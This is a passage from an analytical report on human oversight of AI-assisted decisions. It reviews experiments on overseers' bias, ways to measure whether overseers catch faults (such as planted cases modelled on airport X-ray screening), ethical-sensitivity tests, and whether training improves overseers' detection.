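Letting overseers use their judgement also lets their prejudices affect decisions. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran an early experiment on this with a simple statistical tool like those then used in American courts. They recruited 554 members of the public online, who each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw the tool's estimate. The tool used age, type of offence and criminal history but not race, which the participants could see.

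Participants who saw the tool's advice wrongly predicted a violation for 14.8 per cent of the defendants who did not commit one, compared with 17.7 per cent for participants who did not see it, so the tool helped. But the tool alone was wrong for only 10.1 per cent of these defendants, so participants who departed from its advice tended to make the predictions worse.

They also departed from it differently by race. They went above the tool's estimate 30 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 22 per cent of the time for white defendants, and below it 29 and 37 per cent of the time. To see how strongly the tool influenced people, Green and Chen calculated, for each defendant,

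influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the tool's estimate and c and t are the average estimates of participants without and with the tool. A value of 0 means that people ignored the tool, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. When the tool's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

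Much of this bias was indirect. Race did not significantly predict departures from the tool once Green and Chen accounted for the defendant's other characteristics. Participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so counting the record twice hurt them more. Race did directly affect how far participants followed a higher estimate.

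The effects were modest. On average, participants' estimates ended up 2.4 percentage points above the tool's for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. The participants were not judges, and the tool was far simpler than current AI systems. The study is still useful because it shows how an overseer can unintentionally disadvantage a group by correcting for something the system has already taken into account.

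### A test with professionals

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later studied people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The HR staff chose whom to hire for a task adding numbers, and the bankers chose whom to lend money to. The applicants were drawn from 528 real people who had already done the sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each choice had turned out.

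About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group plainly that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have made little difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. When either AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the experiment, also reports that participants did not rate the discriminatory AI as less fair.

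Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German participants still favoured Germans. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans, and male participants switched from favouring women to favouring men. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. Human oversight therefore did not filter out the generic AI's bias, and it brought bias back into decisions made with the fair AI.

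Leaving the AI's advice alone would also have produced better results. The table shows the average result per choice, in points repaid on a loan of 100 points or in correct sums.

| Group | Actual result | Result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Bankers, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| HR staff, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| HR staff, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

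These figures probably overstate how well the AI performs. The researchers trained it on data from the same group of applicants and did not test it on new ones. The task was also unlike the participants' normal work. Their choices without AI were no better than picking applicants at random, so the task may have given them no way to use their professional experience.

The experiment cannot show which of Rest's components failed. The warning should have made the ethical issue obvious, yet the fairness ratings suggest that many participants did not take it in. Others may have understood it but given it little weight. Participants earned money for choosing productive applicants and nothing for being fair, and the discriminatory AI gave the more profitable advice. The 13 participants who were interviewed described their role as representing their employer and did not express a willingness to challenge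 its guidelines. This suggests a problem of motivation, which would remain even if people were better at noticing ethical issues.

### Harsh marks from an AI

Overseers' corrections can also depend on who seems to have made the mistake. Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were right. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, which made the mark too harsh, while others saw work that deserved 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked the teacher to give their own.

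When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points away from the correct mark if they believed a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points away if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the correct mark by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the distances were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

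An effect of 0.30 points is small, but it falls on students who deserved higher marks, and it could decide whether someone passes. The teachers also left a larger error in place when a mark was too generous than when it was too harsh, whoever had given it. They seem to have used their discretion leniently, which a school may or may not want.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI marks because harshness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is doubtful because teachers in the study rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh. The effect was clear only among teachers who were confident with technology, although the difference between them and less confident teachers is uncertain. These results give no reason to think that technical confidence protects against undue deference.

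### What a defender of judgement can answer

None of the three experiments tested whether people recognise a case that calls for reflection. Participants predicted behaviour, picked applicants or checked marks, and the results show that people often accept or depart from an AI's advice for poor reasons. A defender of the capacity view can reply that someone who counts a criminal record twice lacks the ability in question. This answer works only if there is a way to identify the ability in advance, because otherwise "good judgement" means whatever judgement turned out well.

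Taking discretion away would not remove bias either. If the professionals had followed the generic AI every time, its preference for men would have shaped all their choices. Because they followed both systems inconsistently, they weakened the effect of the generic AI's bias as well as the fair AI's neutrality. Discretion therefore makes decisions fairer when the overseer is less biased than the AI, and an organisation has to measure both to find out.

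An organisation can also limit the grounds on which overseers may override a system. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest basing overrides on factors that only humans can judge, and reviewing the overrides for signs of bias. Under this rule, the caseworker could cite the widow's rent arrears, which the overpayment tool has no data on, but a judge could not cite a criminal record that the risk score already includes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test whether they work.

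Another safeguard is to let the overseer raise a concern and have a second person decide. The caseworker holds back the widow's letter, and a colleague who has never met either of them decides on the instalments. The overseer's concern is still heard, but one person's sympathies have less influence on the decision. However, bringing in a second person takes time, and Petrov had only minutes to decide.

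A second reviewer also cannot correct for bias in what the first one notices. According to Jones, people notice an issue more readily when they feel close to those affected. Suppose a repayment letter would cause hardship for 100 local families and 100 immigrant families, and the caseworker notices 60 of the local families and 30 of the immigrant families. If her colleague approves 90 per cent of the requests from each group, 54 local families and 27 immigrant families get relief. The colleague has treated both groups alike, and nothing in the files he receives looks wrong. Somebody would have to read the letters the caseworker let through to find the other 70 immigrant families.

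## Measuring whether overseers notice what they should

Most measures of oversight leave out the faults that overseers miss. An organisation can easily record how many outputs its overseers changed, but a missed fault leaves no record. In a benefits office, for example, the colleague who approves hardship requests never sees the letters that the caseworker let through. To count misses, somebody has to know beforehand which cases needed attention.

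### Measures that mislead

The override rate is the share of outputs that an overseer changes or rejects. Suppose that Anna and Ben each review 1,000 repayment letters, 50 of which state the wrong sum, and that each overrides 60. If changing a correct letter makes it wrong, their results could look like this:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters corrected (of 50) | 40 | 10 |
| Correct letters changed (of 950) | 20 | 50 |
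| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong letters that go out | 30 | 90 |

Without review, 50 wrong letters would have gone out. Fewer go out with Anna reviewing and many more with Ben, but they have the same override rate and both agree with the AI 94 per cent of the time. A manager who sets a minimum override rate to stop people from approving everything won't learn much either, because anyone can meet it by changing letters at random.

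Asking overseers how vigilant they are has a different weakness, because people can't report faults they didn't notice. In the heart-sound experiment, most participants did not say that the AI had changed, even when the researchers asked. Many tests of AI literacy also rely on self-assessment. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which measured performance. They add that knowing AI systems invent facts is different from catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure.

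### Planted cases

Airports get around the problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real passengers' bags, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If so, she inspects the bag again without the fake image. The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent, quoted by Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*, wrote that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

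The best evidence that the method works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to roughly 85 per cent. Screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real ones, so the hit rate on planted images is better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will miss.

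An organisation could test the people who oversee its AI in the same way. Software in the benefits office could add a letter with a wrong sum, addressed to a claimant who does not exist, to the caseworker's queue, then stop it from being sent after she makes her decision. Evans and colleagues similarly inserted mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work.

A planted fault has to be realistic, and nothing else should give it away. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied the effect of planted threats that look artificial. In some images a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle while everything else lined up with the tray. About one image in six had such a flaw. When 83 screeners searched 600 of these images, badly aligned threats were easier to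 find, but threats in impossible positions were not. Without the alignment flaws, the airport's miss rate on planted images would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Giveaways may matter more in text, where a fictitious claimant with no earlier correspondence could be obvious.

Peh and colleagues found another giveaway while developing a test of how well people work with AI. When they told an AI model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the planted error to the person taking the test. The model now writes an honest draft, and code inserts the errors afterwards. The errors are of types common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source does not contain.

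Their simulations also suggest that a planted fault can be too easy to be a useful test. Given a draft and its source, the model corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. If a second AI can remove such faults before a person sees them, an overseer's success at finding them is weak evidence that the overseer would notice the harder ones that remain.

Testers also need enough cases. The reliability of a score is the share of the differences between people that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

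kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Buser and colleagues found that the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, described their data well. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. By the formula, 400 images would give 0.9.

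A caseworker who reviews 40 letters a day, 2 per cent of them planted, would take about six months to review 100 planted cases and about two years to review 400. An office could plant more cases, but overseers miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common. The cases also have to stay difficult. As the airport's screeners improved, or came to recognise the images, most scored above 90 per cent and became hard to tell apart. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. An earlier study of the same method, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners have to find.

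Immediate feedback also carries a risk, because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests. A caseworker who flags a letter and reads "this was not a test" could make the same mistake.

The airport data also don't include false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. If Ben flagged everything, his hit rate alone would make him look excellent. Of the forms of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, detecting errors is less demanding than "synergy", in which the overseer also trusts the AI when it is right. Planted faults measure only error detection, so testers also have to plant cases they know are sound to measure whether overseers leave good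 work alone.

### Checklists and experiments

Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of testing compliance with the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been warned of her tendency to trust the system too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected problematic outputs and overrode them correctly.

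A checklist is cheap and any auditor can use it. But Anna and Ben could both have taken the same course and have the same stop button, so their office would pass the checklist no matter which of them reviewed the letters. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify it afterwards.

Empirical tests would tell Anna and Ben apart, but they require people who can design and interpret experiments. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money but overlook the most worrying case, in which every box has a tick and the overseers still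 miss most faults. Running a small planted-case test at randomly chosen organisations, including those with perfect checklists, would address that. (The paper is a position paper and does not compare the two methods on real overseers.)

### Tests of ethical sensitivity

Planted errors do not test whether a caseworker would notice that a correct letter could cause a widow to lose her home. Psychologists have built tests for this kind of noticing, mostly for students and professionals. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews such tests, including three that work in notably different ways: the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, the Racial Ethical Sensitivity Test and the Test for Ethical Sensitivity in Science. A fourth test, the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire, comes from nursing.

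| Test | What people do | How answers become a score | Agreement between scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental | Follow four encounters between a dental professional and a patient, then respond as the professional | Scorers check whether the answer recognises issues such as what the patient understands or can afford | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Racial | Watch five videos of intolerance in schools, then answer interview questions | Scorers look for five to nine known issues per video and rate how fully people analyse them | 0.80 to 1.00 at the first sitting, 0.64 to 0.82 at the second |
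| Science | Read about a plan to genetically modify animals for medical research and list three questions to discuss before deciding | Scorers use three levels, from no ethical issue to a full grasp of the problems and who they affect | No published figure |
| Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire | Rate statements about themselves on a seven-point scale | The ratings are the score | No scorers |

Trained scorers can agree fairly well on whether somebody has noticed an issue. The dental test also gives stable results. When students took it twice, about two weeks apart, the average correlation was 0.69, which the Spearman–Brown adjustment raises to 0.90. The figure for the racial test was 0.65. The science test was less stable. Many students who received no ethics teaching between two sittings did noticeably better or worse the second time, and the test's developer, Henriikka Clarkeburn, accepted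 that it measures more than ethical sensitivity.

These tests show how much people overlook. In another study that Jordan reviews, 111 television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and then gave their reactions, without knowing that the researchers were interested in ethics. On average, they mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues the researchers looked for and 1.7 of the six groups of people affected.

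Whether scores predict behaviour is much less certain. Jordan concludes that this kind of evidence is among the weakest in the field, and she reports no study that compares scores on the dental, racial or science test with conduct at work. Dental teachers could at least distinguish a student's ethical sensitivity from technical and social skill. Scores on a computer version of the racial test correlated at 0.59 with a measure of gender bias, but that is a relation between two tests. As preliminary evidence of a link to behaviour, Jordan cites Tenbrunsel and Messick's emissions experiment, which used none of these tests but found that people who saw the choice as an ethical one cooperated more.

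The Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire is the easiest measure to administer, and researchers use it widely. *The level of moral sensitivity among nurses*, a meta-analysis, includes 35 studies from China alone. But respondents rate themselves. *A perspective on moral sensitivity*, a study of dental students and orthodontists, reports an internal consistency of 0.84, and *Validation of a Brazilian version of the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire* (2019) uses the same kind of statistic and factor analysis. Both methods show whether people's answers fit together, but a caseworker who overlooks hardship every day could consistently describe herself as very attentive to it.

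*The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering* describes an attempt to make a test that suits large groups, because scoring answers by hand takes so much work. *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* questions whether earlier instruments measure moral sensitivity at all and argues for tests specific to one field. People who oversee AI would probably need their own test too, since a dentist who quickly notices that a patient is confused may not notice anything wrong with a ranking of staff by health risk.

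Another weakness for oversight is that people who take the dental or racial test know what they are being tested on, whereas an overseer gets no such hint. Jordan describes the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's distinction between perceiving that a situation is a moral one and interpreting it once that is clear. A test whose subject is known in advance skips the first step, which Xie and Cullen's argument depends on.

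The other weakness is that most of these tests reward people for naming more issues but do not penalise them for naming issues that are not there. An exception is a 1996 study in which J. N. Karcher gave 103 auditors three cases each, one with a severe ethical problem, one with a mild problem and one with none, and asked them to list any problems they saw. This design lets researchers count false alarms as well as hits.

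The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest published in 1979, is better known than any of these, but it measures how people reason about a moral problem, not whether they notice one. People read a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They say what he should do, then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. Their score depends on how highly they rank considerations based on moral principles. Because the test supplies both the dilemma and the issues, a caseworker who would have sent the widow's letter without a thought could still reason very well about it once asked whether a benefits office should make a widow homeless over €3,000.

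Scores on the Defining Issues Test and the dental test had a correlation of 0.51 among first-year dental students and 0.24 among third-year students, and the second correlation could be due to chance. Even at 0.51, scores on one test account for only about a quarter of the variation in scores on the other. An employer who selected overseers for good moral reasoning would therefore have little assurance that they would notice when to use it.

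### Needless refusals and a combined test

Tests for people who work with AI are newer, and few have been validated. Peh and colleagues describe CollabSkill, a 2026 research project that observes workers using AI agents on tasks from their own occupations. They also cite a 2026 review that found no validated test of all the skills a person needs to control AI agents, including independently checking the agents' work.

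In the SIAA Standard, a work-sample test by Peh and colleagues, people do realistic tasks with a live AI assistant. The checking tasks require them to catch errors and leave correct content alone, including true statements that sound surprising. Excelling at one doesn't make up for failing at the other. The test also counts it as a false alarm if someone holds, refuses or cancels something that breaks no written rule. The right response is to raise the matter with whoever is entitled to decide.

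Penalising needless refusal corrects the bias towards suspicion in tests that count only hits, but applied strictly it would also penalise some of the restraint that Xie and Cullen want. The widow's letter breaks no written rule, so holding it could count as a needless refusal. Yet if the caseworker emails her manager and lets the letter go out that afternoon, the widow gets it before anyone has decided. A test of ethical oversight should therefore accept a short hold with a referral, and count it as a false alarm only when the case gave no reason for concern. Peh and colleagues have tried their scoring only on simulated candidates, and they work for the institute developing the test commercially, so its value for real people is still unknown.

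A benefits office could combine these ideas. For example, it could assemble 200 letters: 120 ordinary ones, 40 with a factual error, 20 that are accurate but would cause serious hardship, and 20 lookalikes that seem harsh but are harmless, perhaps because the claimant has already agreed to pay in instalments. Caseworkers could approve a letter, correct it, or hold it and refer it to a colleague. The results of three caseworkers might be:

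| | Errors corrected (of 40) | Accurate letters changed (of 160) | Hardship letters held (of 20) | Lookalikes held (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 34 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Eli | 24 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Fay | 28 | 7 | 18 | 17 |

Dana is the best at finding errors but lets most hardship letters through. Fay holds the most hardship letters but also nearly every lookalike, so her sensitivity (d') to hardship is only about 0.2, compared with 1.0 for Dana and 1.6 for Eli. (These figures use a standard correction, also used by Peh and colleagues, that adds half a case to each count so that a perfect score does not produce an infinite d'.) An office would choose Fay as its model overseer if it counted only held hardship letters, or Dana if it counted only corrected errors.

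Twenty hardship letters are too few for firm conclusions about one person. Eli's 15 out of 20 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent, so the office should first use such a test to compare teams or working arrangements. The test should also include many kinds of hardship. In a study of medical students that Jordan reviews, students noticed more issues in a case about a man with HIV than in cases about delirium or infertility counselling, so a score based on one type of case may not apply to others.

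The office would also have to mix the letters into ordinary work over several months. In a single sitting, two letters in five would contain an error or seem harsh, and caseworkers would soon realise what the test was for. If only one letter in 50 were like this, the 80 letters would be spread over 4,000 letters in total.

### Who writes the answer key

Someone has to decide which letters count as hardship and which only resemble it. A wrong sum can be identified by arithmetic, but ethical cases have no equivalent test. Langer and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

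Test developers have usually based their answer keys on professional codes or panels of experts. A code is public and gives consistent answers, but it can leave out important issues. Jordan's example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In the 1970s, a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which people had died, and voted against a recall. He later said that his decision had met legal and professional standards, but questioned whether it had been moral. An answer key based on those standards would not have shown that he missed anything.

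Experts can go beyond the code, but they disagree. If six of ten experts say that a letter needs a hold and the key follows the majority, the other four would fail that item. A test developer could keep only the cases on which nearly all experts agree. But if Jones is right that people notice an issue more readily when there is wide agreement that the act is wrong, those cases are also the easiest to notice. The test would then leave out the cases that overseers most need to be good at. One compromise is to score the agreed cases against the key and include disputed cases with no right answer, giving credit for referring them to someone else.

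Peh and colleagues derive each answer key from written principles. When no principle settles a doubtful answer, the test's owner makes a ruling that applies to later cases, much as in case law. This keeps marking consistent and lets outsiders see why an answer was marked wrong.

The owner of the test also gains a great deal of power. If the benefits office owns it, the managers who approved the wording of the repayment letters also decide whether a caseworker was right to object to that wording. Caseworkers would learn to notice whatever their managers already considered a problem. An outside panel that includes claimants would be more independent, though its members could disagree with the elected officials who set the office's policy. Publishing the panel's rulings and votes would at least let others check whether a low score means that an overseer missed something or disagreed with the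 people who wrote the answer key.

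## Whether training improves recognition

An organisation that can measure what its overseers notice can test whether training helps them notice more. Trainers can explain how AI systems work and where they go wrong, let people experience a system's failures during practice, or teach them to recognise ethical questions. Training is useful only if it raises sensitivity (d'), the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. People who only become more suspicious will reject more sound outputs as well as more faulty ones.

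### Teaching people about AI

The EU's AI Act asks employers to support their staff's AI literacy, and people who know how AI systems fail might catch more of the failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

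Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively. The second group's recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If all six cases were equally hard and the errors didn't affect the doctors' performance on the other three, this group got about 62 per cent of the cases with errors right.

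Doctors with 20 hours of training therefore remained vulnerable to wrong advice, even though nobody made them consult it. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have scored 73 per cent with the same flawed advice, or 60 per cent. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice and not from following bad advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* cannot isolate the effect of training either, because its researchers trained all 60 doctors first. (A later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to how they worked with the AI.)

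Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, included an untrained group. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it predicts words, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The longer text took about four minutes to read. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT answer they could accept or reject. Four of the answers were wrong.

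| | Brief description | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 37% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second was statistically significant. If a rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected correct answer as a false alarm, these averages give a criterion of 0.51 and a sensitivity of 0.73 for the first group, and a criterion of 0.15 and a sensitivity of 0.37 for the second. The text seems to have made students more willing to reject ChatGPT's answers without making them better at identifying the wrong ones.

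The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Its results are consistent with anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in the share of wrong answers that students accepted to a 13-point rise. Students also found it easier to reject a wrong answer than to find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases, although they had just four options.

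Taking longer over a decision also had mixed results. Students who spent longer on ChatGPT's answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were wrong or correct. A course that only tells overseers to slow down and be critical might therefore lead them to reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

Some short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The warning about unfamiliar data is more useful than a general one because it tells people which outputs to doubt. A caseworker who knows that a tool often misreads handwritten forms can check only those forms.

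Practice may also help. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of these prompts left out important information.

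The 76 pupils who had attended the training accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the 40 pupils who had not. The trained pupils accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the untrained pupils (74.4 against 79.2 per cent), so they had not simply become more suspicious. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the untrained pupils. Their final answers scored 11.4 points out of 20, about one point more than the untrained pupils' answers.

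Sensitivity to prompt quality was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. For example, pupils without the workshop tended to get worse answers when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, while workshop pupils did not. If they are right, the workshop helped more with the later steps of Rest's model than with noticing.

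Timetables rather than random assignment determined which classes attended the workshop, so the pupils may have differed in scientific ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. Most of the measures concerned prompts and follow-up questions, whereas an overseer usually has to judge a finished output. Two days is also a short time for a skill that an overseer may need years later.

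### Letting people experience failures

A warning only tells people that a system can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check a system more carefully after seeing it fail. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system in which an automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the tank levels, gas flows and other readings themselves, but they also had two smaller tasks.

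The researchers warned all participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm for half of them and worked perfectly for the other half. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two of the 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for another.

When the aid first missed a fault, 80 per cent of those who had only received the warning missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures during practice. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned group seems to have learned from the first failure in the test what the other group had already learned in practice. The analysis included only 23 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the first gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

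Experiencing missed alarms did not help participants recognise wrong diagnoses. About three-quarters of participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with similar proportions in both groups. Both groups had checked about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify earlier diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants who experienced wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often while the aid was silent.

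Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulation. They warned everyone to check each diagnosis before accepting it. For half of the participants, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one. The table shows how many people followed that last diagnosis.

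| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, people who had experienced one failure made far fewer errors, but almost all of the difference came from those tested after half an hour. After two hours, the groups differed by a single person. The numbers are too small to establish whether the benefit lasts or fades.

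The evidence on checking is more encouraging. Among those who worked for two hours, participants who had experienced a failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and the gap did not shrink. The first group kept checking even as their trust in the aid gradually recovered while it gave correct diagnoses.

Reichenbach and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. Each time an aid is right, people trust it a little more and see less reason to check. If they check less and nothing goes wrong, they are inclined to check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. A warning may do little to stop the first loop because every correct diagnosis seems to contradict the warning.

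Experiencing failure could also work better than a general warning because it leads people to check more readings, and the extra evidence can help them tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Neither experiment reports how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, so this explanation remains untested.

More checking also has limits. Of the 11 people who followed the last wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the necessary readings. Four had looked at them but could not correctly recall what they had seen. One had understood that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway. Training that taught only which screens to open might have helped the first six.

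The Berlin experiments suggest that training can reduce automation bias if people experience the relevant kind of failure, but some participants still made errors. These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of a system and the ways each can fail. That is feasible for a simulation in which only a few components can break, but no trainer can demonstrate every mistake a language model could make. The model can invent a source, omit a condition, misread a table or answer a different question from the one asked. Becker and colleagues found a similar limit in visual search, where extra practice images helped most with the kind of target that appeared in them most often.

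Suppose that a benefits office's repayment letters contain 100 faults a year: 70 wrong sums, 20 letters sent to the wrong person and 10 demands based on an outdated rule. Caseworkers catch half of each kind. If practice with wrong sums raises their catch rate to 80 per cent, but only for wrong sums, they will catch 71 faults instead of 50. The office would rightly consider that a success, but its caseworkers would still miss half of the demands based on an outdated rule. Those faults might do the most harm, because the same rule could affect many claimants.

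The value of practice also depends on having information to check the system's output against. Participants in the simulation could verify every diagnosis from independent readings. An admissions officer who sees only scores could be shown ten wrong rankings in training and still be unable to recognize another one later.

### Teaching ethical recognition

It is easier to show a caseworker a wrong sum and its correction than to show her everything that could make an accurate letter unjust. Still, universities and companies have taught ethics for decades, and several reviews have pooled evaluations of their courses.

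The results give little reason to expect that an ordinary ethics course will make people notice more ethical issues. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined evaluations of 25 programmes and found that the programmes had a minimal effect on outcomes related to ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Of these, awareness is the closest to ethical sensitivity.

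*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, which combined 26 evaluations, describes the overall effect as modest. The effect depended on course content, how instructors taught it, and how evaluators measured success. The choice of measure matters because an average across measures can hide a failure to improve recognition. Suppose a course raises students' knowledge of ethical rules by 0.8 standard deviations and their reasoning about set dilemmas by 0.4, but leaves their ability to notice ethical problems unchanged. The average gain is 0.4, although the students would overlook as many problems as before.

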